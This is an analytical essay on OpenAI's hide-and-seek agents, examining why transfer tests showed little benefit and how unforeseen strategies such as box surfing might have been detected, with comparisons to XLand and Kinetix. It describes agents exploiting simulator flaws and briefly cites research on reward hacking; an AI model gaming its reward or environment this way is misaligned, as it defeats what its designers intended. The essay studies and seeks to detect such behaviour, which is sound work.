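"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" does not measure how entangled the agents' skill representations are. The evidence for entanglement in its introduction is the small benefit of pretraining, which is the result entanglement is supposed to explain. The best support is that the phase 1 policy did about as well on construction as the later ones. This suggests that the building skill didn't carry over, but it doesn't explain why.

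Object Counting fits the conjecture badly. It is one of the two tests that supposedly required the agents to reuse skills, but the simulator holds the agent in place throughout, so there is no skill for it to reuse.

### What the test procedure may have destroyed

A more mundane possibility is that the researchers removed the skill themselves when they reset the last layer. But if the LSTM's output still contained everything needed to steer a box, training could probably rebuild such a simple layer quickly.

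But the rest of the network trains at the same time. While the last layer is still close to random, the corrections that pass back through it to the earlier layers are partly arbitrary and may damage what those layers had learned. To check this, researchers could keep the original last layer, or train only the new layer until it works and then train the others too. If the reset is the cause, the policies that had built forts should then do better than the phase 1 policy.

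Even without a reset, fine-tuning can erase a skill before the agent gets to use it. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, by Maciej Wołczyk and colleagues, gives an example with a simulated robot arm. The task had four stages: hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a bolt out of a wall, and push an object around a wall. The pretrained agent could already do the last two but not the first two.

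During ordinary fine-tuning, the agent lost the later skills while it was learning the earlier ones. After 100,000 steps, its success rate on the final stage had fallen to zero, although it still gave a high probability to some of the correct actions. It later relearned the stage in a different way. Ordinary fine-tuning gave almost the same results as training from scratch. Wołczyk and colleagues then added behavioural cloning, which kept training the agent to repeat its old choices on stored examples from pretraining. With this addition, the agent completed all four stages 80% of the time.

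So a transfer test can make a real skill look absent. The result may well be relevant to hide-and-seek, because the agents in two of that study's three environments learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), as the hide-and-seek agents did. PPO limits how much each update can change the policy's choices, but only in situations from the current batch of experience, so it does little to protect behaviour in situations the agent has stopped visiting.

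The robot, however, had to learn something new before its old skills became useful. In Shelter Construction the boxes are available from the first timestep, so a hider's building skill should be useful immediately if it survives the reset. Forgetting could explain the result only if the reset first made the agent so clumsy that it seldom got boxes near the cylinder and lost the finer parts of its skill in the meantime.

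Adding rehearsal to the construction tests would be a natural check, but a failure would be hard to interpret. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that retaining old behaviour can hold an agent back if that behaviour suits the new task poorly, and a hider's habit of pulling boxes towards itself might suit construction poorly. A more direct check would be to pause the fine-tuning periodically, put the original last layer back, return the agent to hide-and-seek and count its forts. If it stopped building them within the first few updates, fine-tuning would be erasing the skill.

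### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose the ability to learn anything new, called loss of plasticity, whether or not it remembers what it learned before. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* with a simulated ant that learned to walk by PPO. When they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million timesteps, the ant did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even when the friction stayed constant, its performance rose for about 3 million timesteps and then collapsed, and after 20 million it failed in every episode. By then most of the units in its network had gone dormant.

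Restoring a network's plasticity, its ability to keep learning, doesn't also prevent forgetting. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a change to the network's units that helped agents keep learning but did not let them reuse their past experience effectively. Researchers have also proposed competing explanations for the loss of plasticity. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites, among others, a study on dormant units and one that attributes the loss to the curvature of the function that training minimises.

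Some features of hide-and-seek training may have put the agents at risk of losing plasticity. Dohare and colleagues found that two popular methods, the Adam optimiser and normalisation, made the loss of plasticity worse, and the hide-and-seek agents trained with Adam and layer normalisation. A penalty on large parameters often reduced this problem, but hide-and-seek training used such a penalty with a coefficient of only one millionth. However, Baker and colleagues observed that layer normalisation improved transfer in their own experiments.

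A severe loss of plasticity is unlikely, because the agents learned box surfing after 380 million episodes. Lock and Return is stronger evidence, because the policies had to learn a new task outside the game and the one with the most training did best. To explain the construction results, a loss of plasticity would have to affect construction but not navigation.

A mild loss of plasticity could still explain why the finished policy learned Shelter Construction slightly more slowly than a randomly initialized one. If so, the phase 1 policy should learn the task faster than the phase 6 policy, and reinitializing any dormant units in the phase 6 policy should close the gap. The published scores show no clear trend of this kind, but they might not reveal a slight one.

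### Tasks that a beginner can learn

Perhaps the construction tests are too easy to learn from scratch. In the game, forts took about 25 million episodes to appear. Baker and colleagues describe tool use as a difficult exploration problem, because only a very specific set of actions increases the reward.

In Shelter Construction, by contrast, a single box that blocks 15 rays for the last 120 timesteps adds 15 × 0.001 × 120 = 1.8 to a score with a range of 15. Construction from Blueprint also rewards most moves in the right direction. An untrained agent can therefore learn from its first lucky push. Hide-and-seek may have taught the agents that boxes are worth moving, but that knowledge saves little training time on these tests.

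Researchers could test whether easy rewards hid a benefit of pretraining by rewarding the agent only for a finished shelter. A randomly initialized network would then hardly ever reach the reward, so a policy with any tendency to enclose things would have a large advantage. But easy rewards explain why a pretrained agent would do no better than one trained from scratch better than they explain why it would learn more slowly. Pretraining also helped a little on Lock and Return and Sequential Lock, even though those tasks reward partial progress too.

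Further results from Baker and colleagues make it harder to blame only the procedure or the rewards. They gave the same tests to policies trained only to explore. The better these policies were at moving boxes, the better they did on Shelter Construction, as well as on Lock and Return and Sequential Lock. The explorers presumably went through the same reset and fine-tuning, and they received the same easy rewards. If those had cancelled every benefit of experience with boxes, the explorers should all have done equally well. Some of what they had learned evidently carried over, so the problem may be what agents learn from hide-and-seek in particular.

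In Construction from Blueprint, by contrast, the better box movers adapted faster early in the new training but may have been more likely to fail later. We would roughly expect this if a useful skill survived the reset and fine-tuning then gradually weakened it. Both results are suggestive at best, because the explorers also differed in whether they had trained alone or in groups.

### How much skill does a fort require?

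"Fort building" names a result that quite different skills can produce, but all the explanations so far assume the agents had a general building skill to lose. Baker and colleagues also trained agents in a simpler arena with one room in a corner. The room's walls already exist, and the hiders "build a fort" by pushing two boxes into the doorways. In that arena, an agent that could only plug gaps would be described as building a fort, and so would one that could enclose a space anywhere.

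In the main arena the hiders can do more than this. At least two of the forts in the sample games consist of three boxes, with no mention of a wall. Other runs suggest, however, that walls matter a great deal. The team trained new agents with less and less random variation between games and recorded how many phases appeared:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Phases |
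|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2, with boxes as movable shields |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2, with boxes as movable shields |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

The settings in the second and fifth rows differ only in the walls. In the fifth, lone hiders never learned to build a proper fort. Both construction tests use a similar setting, with a lone agent in an open room.

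One likely reason is that an enclosure without walls needs more boxes, and a single hider has only 96 timesteps to fetch them. Teams of one to three did reach ramp defence without walls, so forts in the open are possible with enough builders. The finished agents had trained in teams of all three sizes and with random walls, so they may be better at building such forts than the lone hiders in the fifth row. But nobody has published how often a finished agent closes a fort when it is alone and in the open.

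The table is some evidence that variety produces general skills, but an agent's skill only has to be general over what the designers varied, which was the number of players, the boxes and the layout. The purpose of building was always to stay hidden. OpenAI expects agents to develop more general skills if they have to use them in more contexts.

### New arenas without further training

The best evidence that the agents' skill was general comes from a different experiment. Baker and colleagues put trained policies into games with more hiders, ramps or boxes than in any game used for training. This is called zero-shot testing because the policies get no further training. The team left the whole network unchanged, including its last layer.

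The agents had trained with one to three hiders and two ramps. With four to six hiders, or with three or four ramps, the hiders' reward fell only gradually. With more than nine boxes it was very stable, though it declined slowly. The researchers conclude that the policies generalise to slightly larger numbers of hiders, ramps and boxes.

Some decline is inevitable even if the hiders are as skilled as before, because the whole team loses when a seeker sees any one of them. If each of *n* hiders is out of sight with probability *p*, independently of the others, the average reward per timestep is

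2*pⁿ* − 1.

With *p* = 0.9, the formula gives 0.46 for three hiders and 0.06 for six. The real decline should be smaller, because hiders who share a fort are not independent, but the formula shows that reward can fall without any loss of skill.

A stable reward doesn't prove that the skill held up, either. The seekers use the same policy as the hiders and are just as far from their training conditions. If having ten or more boxes impairs both teams equally, the reward hardly changes. To test whether the skill held up, researchers could measure how well the forts are closed, using rays like those in Shelter Construction, instead of relying on the outcome of the game.

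These trials rule out the idea that the agents had learned a fixed routine for a certain number of objects. They don't show whether an agent could put a box on a mark on the floor, because the goal, reward and opponents were the same as in training.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish what a system knows (its competence) from how it behaves when a situation calls for that knowledge (its performance). Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Native English speakers occasionally say "swimmed" although they know the correct form, which is a lapse in performance. If they can't follow a sentence in Mandarin, they lack the competence.

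Researchers remove possible obstacles to find out which kind of failure they are seeing. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists had them watch puppet shows instead, the babies looked longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests that they already knew about gravity. Removing an obstacle can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees can't speak English, perhaps because of their vocal tracts, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone concludes that we can then be more confident that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

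If OpenAI is right about the latent skill, the hide-and-seek agents are like the babies. The reset layer, the fine-tuning and the missing inputs are obstacles that have nothing to do with placing boxes. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) raises the same concern about language models. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank in which a task's incidental demands hid what a model could do.

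But the distinction also works against OpenAI, since a narrow competence may produce a good performance. If we see a person build a tight shelter out of crates, we can safely assume that they could also put a crate on a chalk mark. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that we can't reason this way about machines, according to Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence*, which discusses an interview with him. The claim that the agents have a latent skill for moving objects precisely seems to depend on this kind of reasoning. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) gives a case study of how human bias can affect how researchers interpret such results.

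The narrower reading seems more likely. It explains why the construction scores didn't jump when forts appeared, and it fits the trouble that lone hiders had in the open. Still, the tests were difficult for the agents in so many ways that poor results can't rule out a skill the tests failed to reveal.

The two readings are also similar. If a building skill is so entangled with hiding that an agent can't use it for anything else, it is, for most purposes, a narrow skill. The readings still lead to different predictions, because if the agents have the competence, some modest change to the test should reveal it.

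### Experiments that would decide

The transfer tests changed both the task and the network, so we can't tell which change hurt performance. The zero-shot trials don't settle this, because they kept the network the same but hardly changed the task. No test gave the unchanged network a new building problem.

Researchers could test for fort building by presenting Shelter Construction as a game of hide-and-seek. They could put two hiders in an open arena and fix one to the floor in place of the cylinder. Because hiders share a reward, the free hider would have to hide its teammate as well as itself. All the inputs would be familiar, and the agents would need no reset or fine-tuning. The teammate would have to be firmly fixed, because in another game Baker and colleagues designed, hiders learned to push immobile seekers into a corner.

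If the free hider built a fort around its teammate, it could build in a place it hadn't chosen, an ability the original test would have missed. If it shut itself in and left its teammate exposed, its apparently general skill would be closer to a habit of surrounding itself with boxes. The same policy should also play with both hiders free, to check that it can build in the open at all. A failure with the fixed teammate would be less conclusive than a success, because hiders have always had teammates that could walk to the fort, and the free hider may act as if this one can too.

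Testing the entanglement explanation requires an experiment inside the network, like the one Bush and colleagues ran on their Sokoban agent. Researchers could train a probe to read where a hider is about to take a box, then change that destination in the LSTM state. If the hider took the box to the new spot and continued building, its network would have a separable dragging skill, contrary to the entanglement explanation. If researchers could not find such a destination, or if changing it disrupted everything else the hider was doing, entanglement would be more plausible.

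Another experiment could use agents that certainly know how to enclose a place they didn't choose. In one variant of the game, Baker and colleagues gave three hiders an extra reward for eating food that kept reappearing at different spots in a central square of an open arena. When the square's sides were a fifth as long as the arena's, the hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square. When the square's sides were a quarter as long as the arena's, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

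One could test the food agents on Shelter Construction, with the usual reset and fine-tuning, alongside ordinary hide-and-seek agents that had the same amount of training. If the food agents learned much faster than the ordinary agents, that would show that the procedure can detect a suitable building skill and that the ordinary agents probably never had one. If the food agents did no better than a random network, the most likely explanation would be a problem with the test.

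## Could tests chosen in advance have caught box surfing?

None of the five transfer tests requires an agent to ride a box. In four of them an agent couldn't do so, because the arena has no ramp. The researchers learned about box surfing from the game, and it surprised them.

### How an agent rides a box

Box surfing depends on two rules of the simulator. When an agent moves, the simulator applies a force to its body, whether or not the agent is touching the ground. When an agent grabs, the simulator binds it to the nearest object for as long as it keeps choosing that action. Both simplifications are harmless when the agent is on the floor, but when an agent stands on a box and grabs it, the force that moves the agent also moves the box.

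A real person couldn't box surf. Someone who tries to walk forwards on a crate pushes it backwards with their feet as hard as it pushes them forwards, so the person and the crate together get no net push. In the simulation, the force that moves the agent forwards isn't matched by a backwards force on the box. If the force is F and the agent and box have masses m and M, the pair accelerates at F / (m + M), reduced by any friction.

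*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* illustrates box surfing with a game in which a lone hider locks both ramps and shuts itself in a fort made of two boxes and an interior wall. Locked ramps can't be moved, but any agent can still climb them, so the seeker uses one to get onto a square box, then rides the box to the fort and gets in. Quanta Magazine points out that riding also lets a seeker look over walls as it moves.

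The first four strategies did not surprise the team, since they follow from features the designers had included on purpose: boxes block the view, ramps lead over walls and locks hold objects in place. By the same reasoning, ramp defence should have ended the contest. Box surfing follows from the movement rule, and nobody had worked out what that rule allowed an agent to do on top of a box. OpenAI writes that the agents found strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

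Baker and colleagues describe box surfing both as a phase of emergent tool use and as an example of agents exploiting small inaccuracies in the environment's design. Both descriptions seem fair. They also think the arena is unlikely to produce more than six strategies, which may be right, although they previously expected only four.

### Other behaviour that nobody planned

Before the team penalised agents for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally learned to run away endlessly with a box, according to the technology site Packt Hub. On an unlimited plain, a hider behind a moving box can stay out of sight without building anything. Agents now lose 10 points for going too far outside an 18-metre square, while a hider earns at most 1 point per timestep for staying hidden.

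Other tricks relied on flaws in the physics engine, such as one that let hiders push ramps out through the walls. According to an OpenAI social media post reproduced by The Sociable, seekers found they could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

Some surprises didn't involve a flaw in the physics. Baker and colleagues also designed a food-protection game with three hiders, two seekers and seven elongated boxes. Fifty pellets of food lie in a central square two thirds as wide as the arena. Whenever a seeker collects a pellet, every seeker gets 3 points and every hider loses 3. Only the hiders can move for the first 100 of the 200 timesteps. The hiders can't move for the last 60, when the seekers can collect food. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible.

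The hiders trapped the seekers instead. While the seekers were still immobile, two hiders pushed them into a corner of the arena. The third followed at a distance, then fetched a box and began to close off the corner, leaving its teammates room to get out. The hiders also learned to use two elongated boxes to make the trap secure. This took about 70 billion samples of training, or 350 million games if each timestep counts as one sample.

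The designers had stopped the seekers from acting, but other agents could still push them around. The hiders still learned to trap the seekers when the rules changed. In the original version, the hiders lost points for being close to the walls after the preparation period. Without this penalty, they learned to build the trap with half as much training, and one hider stayed inside it with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the game, learning took twice as long, and the hiders stayed near the centre and used an elongated box to push the seekers towards the corner.

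### Which strategies had a test?

The table sets the six phases of hide-and-seek against the transfer tests.

| Phase | Closest test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | None | There is no other agent to chase or escape from |
| Fort building | Shelter Construction and Construction from Blueprint | Interior walls, and any need to hide |
| Ramp use | Sequential Lock | Getting into a shelter that an opponent has built |
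| Ramp defence | Lock and Return, in part | The ramp, and moving it out of reach |
| Box surfing | None | The whole strategy |
| Surf defence | Sequential Lock, in part | A free choice of which box to lock next |

Two of the six phases had no corresponding test, and two more had only a partial one. This isn't necessarily a mistake. The team chose abilities it believed agents might eventually learn, such as object permanence, navigation and construction, which would be useful in many settings. Riding a box is useful only in a simulator with this movement rule. But tests chosen this way measure skills their designers anticipated, so an unanticipated skill can affect the scores only by helping or hindering agents on those tests.

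Box surfing could have happened in Sequential Lock, the one test with ramps. An agent might ride a loose box to a wall and drop into the next room instead of dragging a ramp there. Its score would rise because it locked the boxes sooner, but becoming quicker with ramps would raise the score in the same way. Scores on this test improved over the phases, but Baker and colleagues don't report how the agents crossed the walls.

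People watching games can discover a skill nobody anticipated, but only if they see it and recognise it. A seeker gliding across the arena on top of a box is easy to recognise, but this behaviour is rare at first. If a behaviour occurs in one game out of 1,000, a person who watches 100 games has about a 10% chance of seeing it.

### Would a broader measure have raised the alarm?

A general measure, such as how far the boxes move, might change when agents find a new strategy, even if researchers didn't anticipate that strategy. The change could prompt them to watch some games and find out why.

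Baker and colleagues already had eight statistics on movement and locking, which helped them recognise the phases of training. When the seekers learned to surf, the only change in these statistics was a slight increase in box movement after the preparation period.

The statistic may have been a poor detector because it records only the box that moves furthest. Suppose this box usually moves 6 metres because an agent drags it, and the seekers start to surf in one game out of five, taking a box 8 metres. The average rises from 6 metres to

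0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.4 metres.

Seekers that dragged boxes a little further while searching could produce the same rise.

Researchers could set an alarm for changes this small, but they would get more false alarms. If they checked all eight statistics after every million episodes until surf defence appeared, they would make 8 × 458 = 3,664 checks. With a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check, they would get about 37 of them. Watching a few games after each alarm would be manageable, so the box-movement statistic might have led someone to surfing if they had taken a slight rise seriously.

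*Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) describes a more general method. A program receives recordings of what the agents did, but not their rewards or networks. It compresses each recording into one short list of numbers for the group and another for each agent, and learns to reconstruct the agents' actions from these lists. A penalty discourages it from storing every detail. Recordings of similar behaviour get similar numbers, so they form clusters that a person can inspect.

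They tried it on a simple game in which two agents each earn a point per timestep if both are in region A, or if one is in A and the other in B. In one training run, the clusters showed that the agents switched back and forth between two joint behaviours, and that only one agent was changing its preference. All the successful combinations earn the same reward, so a reward curve could easily have hidden these switches.

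Omidshafiei and colleagues then applied the method to four of OpenAI's released hide-and-seek policies, from the phases of running and chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence. They recorded 100 games from each, with two hiders, two seekers, three boxes and one ramp, and shuffled the recordings together. The program produced clusters that matched OpenAI's labels well, without access to those labels.

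This is good evidence that an unlabelled measure can detect a change of strategy, but box surfing was not among the four phases. It might also have been harder to separate from the others. Fort building and ramp defence came out as slightly more alike than ramp use and ramp defence, perhaps because the seekers have trouble finding the hiders in both. Surfing and ramp use are also alike, since in both a seeker drags an object into position, climbs it and drops into the fort. A program that groups games by their overall course might therefore put surfing and ramp use together. Adding recordings from the surfing phase would test this.

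### Testing every combination

Another way to avoid guessing is to test every combination within some range. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, did this with agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. It earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Twelve agents trained on one object only, and 96 others went on to train on a second. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps.

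Brown and Young combined four colours with six shapes, including one colour and two shapes that no agent had been trained to pursue. This gave 24 objects, or 276 pairs. They put each agent in 100 mazes with every pair, for 27,600 episodes per agent, and recorded which object it reached first, if any. Training had never rewarded an agent for choosing between most of these objects.

The choices were nonetheless fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object an Elo rating, as if the objects were chess players and an agent's choice decided each game. Ratings fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near ties. Shape usually mattered more than colour. After training on a second goal, agents kept a preference for features of their first goal, even when the second goal lacked them.

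Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which each feature has a value and training raises the values of the goal's features until they add up to a target. Here is a simplified version in which the target is 1, all features are equally easy to learn and every value starts at 0:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
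| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the last row, red is already worth 0.5 when the second stage begins, so red and diamond each need to gain only 0.25. The agent still values crosses, values red more than before, and values diamonds half as much as an agent trained only on the red diamond does. Brown and Young observed all three effects in their agents.

The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature to change the value of another. Fitted to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, the model had an average prediction error of 0.151. Uniform guessing had an error of 0.368, and the best possible model that adds up feature values separately for each agent had an error of 0.125. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well as the full model, at 0.153,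 so order explains little of the overall variation.

These results are a limited guide to hide-and-seek. Brown and Young tested agents at the end of a training stage, so they can't say when within a stage a preference appeared, and they trained each agent with only one random seed. Their grid covers only colour and shape. If an agent had found a way through the maze walls, the tests would have recorded only that it reached an object.

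They are ultimately interested in AI systems that go through several stages of training. They cite several studies of unexpected and often concerning behaviour in such systems, including *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high reward in training without doing the task as intended.

Researchers can also repeat fixed tests throughout training without deciding in advance what a good result would be. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) took 13 checkpoints from one agent's training and had every pair play each other in several set scenarios. One was hide-and-seek, which was not a training game. Another resembled Chicken, in which each player does best by holding firm while the other gives way. As training went on, the agent collaborated more with copies of itself but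 tended to dominate very early checkpoints.

Combining these two approaches could have caught box surfing. Researchers could put a seeker outside a closed fort, with a ramp and a spare box some distance away, and lock each object in turn. They would run every checkpoint through all four combinations, without any further training, and record whether the seeker gets in:

| Ramp | Spare box | First phase in which the seeker should get in |
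|---|---|---|
| Loose | Loose | Ramp use |
| Loose | Locked | Ramp use |
| Locked | Loose | Box surfing |
| Locked | Locked | None |

The designers would have written "none" in the third row too, since they thought a locked ramp was useless to the seekers. A success there would have shown they were wrong. If the seeker then failed with both objects locked, they would have known that it needed the loose box, and a single video would have shown how it used the box. To include the third row, they only had to vary the locks systematically and run a test that looked hopeless.

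This grid would still miss the trap in the food-protection game, because it records only whether a seeker enters a fort. Checking for events that the designers consider impossible would take less work and catch more of the surprises. Such events include an agent travelling far from any ramp without touching the floor, a ramp ending up outside the walls, or a seeker changing position while it is supposed to be immobile. Each check takes little code, but the designers first have to notice the assumption it tests.

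## Have agents trained on more varied tasks given such tests a clearer signal?

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* suggests that if agents trained in richer environments and needed each skill for several purposes, their skills might generalise better and transfer tests might show clearer differences. Two later projects trained agents on far more varied tasks and then tested them on handmade ones. In both, the trained agents beat agents that started from scratch by much more than the slight leads of 2019. However, the projects also differed from the 2019 work in other ways.

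### XLand

XLand, which DeepMind introduced in 2021, is a space of three-dimensional worlds with ramps, raised floors and movable objects. Each world can be used for many games. A player's goal consists of simple relations such as "near", "on", "holding" and "seeing", joined by "and", "or" and "not". Hide-and-seek needs only one relation per player, because the seeker has to see its opponent and the hider has to avoid being seen. A player earns 1 point for each timestep in which its goal is satisfied, and an episode lasts 900 timesteps.

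The agent in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* trained on 700,000 games. It received its goal as an input, so it could attempt a new game without further training. The researchers kept 42 handmade tasks out of the training, including hide-and-seek, capture the flag and a task in which the agent has to stop a ball from rolling down a slope. On a selection of these tasks, they compared three agents:

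| Agent | Average score as a share of 900 |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on the task | 9% |
| General agent without further training | 39% |
| General agent after fine-tuning | 77% |

The true shares of the best possible score are higher, since even a perfect agent needs time to reach the objects.

The researchers also report that fine-tuning improved scores by 340% on average. This can be consistent with a rise from 39% to 77%, because an average of percentage gains gives great weight to tasks with low starting scores. For example, if one task improves from 60% to 84% (a 40% gain) and another from 10% to 74% (a 640% gain), the average gain is 340%, but the average score rises only from 35% to 79%.

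Across all the handmade tasks, the general agent averaged 585 points without fine-tuning, or 65% of 900. The tasks chosen for fine-tuning were therefore probably harder than the rest, and the agent would have had less room to improve on a typical handmade task.

In most of the tasks, the agent trained from scratch never earned a point. It trained for 100 million timesteps, or about 111,000 episodes, the same as the fine-tuned agent. XLand gives no reward for getting closer to a goal, so an agent starting from scratch has nothing to learn from until it happens to satisfy the goal. Even on XLand's ordinary training tasks, agents learned no meaningful policy when the researchers removed the methods that helped them explore and that selected suitable tasks. With those methods, agents took 16 billion timesteps, 160 times as many as in this test, to earn any reward at all in 84% of tasks.

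The 39% shows that the general agent could already do something useful in games it had never played. I find it more informative than the gap between 77% and 9%, because it doesn't depend on how quickly an untrained agent learns.

### Following the XLand agent through training

The hide-and-seek matches between 13 XLand checkpoints come closest to the 2019 comparison of six phases. Each pair played in 1,000 worlds. Later checkpoints tended to be better both as hiders and as seekers, and the results showed no sign of the forgetting that can happen when agents train against each other. Progress alternated between the roles several times. At first, newer checkpoints became better hiders while the earliest remained the best choice of seeker. Later, seeking improved while hiding did not.

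The agent had never trained on hide-and-seek or against these checkpoints, but it had played games in which its goal was to see the other player. The improvement must have come from those and other games, so this is a clearer case of transfer than the 2019 construction results. But winning at hide-and-seek depends on many abilities, which this test combines into one score. If the agent's memory for hidden objects had worsened while its movement improved, as may have happened in OpenAI's agents, the score might not have shown it.

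One of XLand's videos raises the same problem as the fort-building videos. The agent has to reach a pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp leading up to it, a situation that could not occur in training. It looks around, then starts throwing objects about. After about five seconds, a slab lands against the upper floor. The agent freezes the slab in place with a gadget and walks up it.

This looks like deliberate ramp building, but the researchers also suggest that the agent may simply disturb its surroundings when it doesn't know what to do. Results on other handmade tasks favour that second explanation. When the agent had to build several ramps to climb several floors, it never scored. If lucky throws produced a usable ramp in one episode out of five, they would produce two in a row in only one out of 25.

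The agent also never scored when it had to build a ramp across a chasm. It fell in and couldn't get out. Although it had trained on 700,000 games, none of the training worlds had contained a place a player couldn't escape, so the agent had never had a reason to avoid one.

Fine-tuning could remove at least one such limit. In another task, a player followed the agent, and the agent had to lead it onto a particular floor. The agent never managed this without further training, but did so consistently after 30 minutes of fine-tuning on an easy version of the task.

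### Kinetix

DeepMind continued the XLand research in 2023. *Kinetix* counts both projects as notable exceptions among training environments, most of which offer only a narrow range of scenarios. Its own levels vary the physics but keep the goal the same. Every level is two-dimensional and contains a green shape and a blue shape, which the agent has to bring together without letting the green shape touch anything red. The agent controls whatever motors and thrusters the level contains, so it may have to make a robot walk in one level and play pinball in another.

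A program generates tens of millions of levels at random, but most are trivial or impossible. The researchers therefore measured the agent's success rate *p* on a large sample of levels, trained it on those with the highest values of

*p*(1 − *p*),

and repeated this as it improved. A level that the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, and one that it solves nine times out of ten scores 0.09. Levels that it always or never solves score 0, so they drop out.

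The researchers trained agents for 5 billion timesteps, then tested them on unseen handmade levels the same size as their training levels. Agents solved most of the small levels and some of the medium ones without fine-tuning. On the large levels, progress was slow and sometimes reversed, perhaps because more of the large random levels were impossible and agents learned nothing from them.

A further test isolated a single skill, as the 2019 tests tried to do. The researchers put the blue shape out of reach at the top of a level and measured whether the agent moved its body directly underneath. They tested a car, a snake, a body with thrusters and 2,000 randomly generated bodies. An agent that acted at random showed no correlation between the positions of the body and the blue shape. The trained agent steered the car and the thruster body very well and the snake slightly less well. The correlation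 was weaker for the random bodies, but still positive. This is good evidence of a general skill, because the agent had to work out how to move each body from the scene alone.

One fine-tuning test used a level called Car-Ramp, in which a car has to jump a gap. The car must first back away from the goal to gain speed, and the agent loses reward while it does so. An agent trained from scratch for 1 billion timesteps never reached the goal. The general agent had never seen the level but solved it in about 5% of attempts, and it solved the level reliably after a little fine-tuning.

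That 5% is enough to make a difference. In 60 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%,

so the general agent soon has a success to learn from. The agent that started from nothing only ever learned that backing away costs reward. The general agent had used five times as many timesteps beforehand, but an agent that hasn't succeeded once in a billion timesteps might not do so in five billion either.

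The researchers stress that such cases are exceptions, occurring in only two of the 74 handmade levels. The Car-Ramp result also relies on a single pretrained agent. Agents in Kinetix need no memory because they see the whole scene at every moment, so we can't infer from these results how more varied training would affect performance on Object Counting or Lock and Return.

### How much of this is due to variety?

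The larger benefits fit the forecast, but several other differences could have contributed to them:

| | Hide-and-seek | XLand | Kinetix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | One game with random layouts | 700,000 games in random worlds | Tens of millions of random levels |
| How the agent can tell what a test requires | Only by learning from its reward | The goal is an input | Colours mark the goal, and the rule never changes |
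| Reward for partial progress in the test | Yes, except in Object Counting | No | Yes, but it can mislead |
| Agents in the fine-tuning comparison without general training | From scratch, and count-based exploration | From scratch | From scratch |
| Benefit after fine-tuning | Slight, on three of five tests | 77% against 9% | Usually large, but one level was slower |

The goal may be the most important difference. A hide-and-seek policy has to discover during fine-tuning, with a newly reset last layer, what to do with a construction site. In XLand and Kinetix, the agent can act sensibly from the first timestep, so no layers need to be reset and fine-tuning starts from behaviour that already partly works.

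An XLand experiment shows how useful a goal input can be. In 500 test tasks, the researchers changed the agent's goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. The agent did almost as well as when they also cleared its memory to simulate a fresh start. Its skills were evidently not tied to the goal it had been pursuing, which is roughly the opposite of the entangled skills that Baker and colleagues suspected in their agents.

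But the separation was partly built in. In XLand's network, an LSTM that doesn't receive the goal processes what the agent sees, and a separate part then combines the LSTM's output with the goal. Training on varied games rewarded the agent for using this design well, but we can't tell how a network without this design would have done after the same training.

XLand's own comparisons suggest that variety is not enough. The researchers trained versions of their agent for 20 billion timesteps and compared their tenth-percentile scores across the test tasks. Removing the method that adjusted each agent's training settings reduced the score by about 20%. Also replacing the goal-processing network with a simpler one reduced it by roughly another 30%. The largest drop, about 65%, came when the researchers kept everything else but stopped selecting tasks to suit the agent's current ability. That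 agent still had an enormous variety of games to learn from, but many were too easy or too hard to be useful.

In hide-and-seek, opponents that keep improving play a similar role, but they can't give an agent a new use for its skills. A hider may face improving seekers for 458 million episodes without ever having a reason to move a box to a marked spot.

The fine-tuning comparisons also lack an agent trained on only a few tasks for just as many billions of timesteps, so they can't separate the effect of variety from that of the amount of practice. DeepMind already had agents trained only on games with a single relation, which it used as other players in its test tasks. Fine-tuning those agents on the same handmade tasks would have helped, especially if they had trained for equally long.

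Varied training also makes it more likely that a test resembles something the agent has practised. In *Kinetix*, the random generator could in principle have produced all the handmade levels. OpenAI's five tests of 2019 were further from its agents' training, because the rewards had nothing to do with hiding. The XLand and Kinetix tests are therefore partly like the trials of hide-and-seek with extra boxes and ramps, in which OpenAI's agents also did fairly well.

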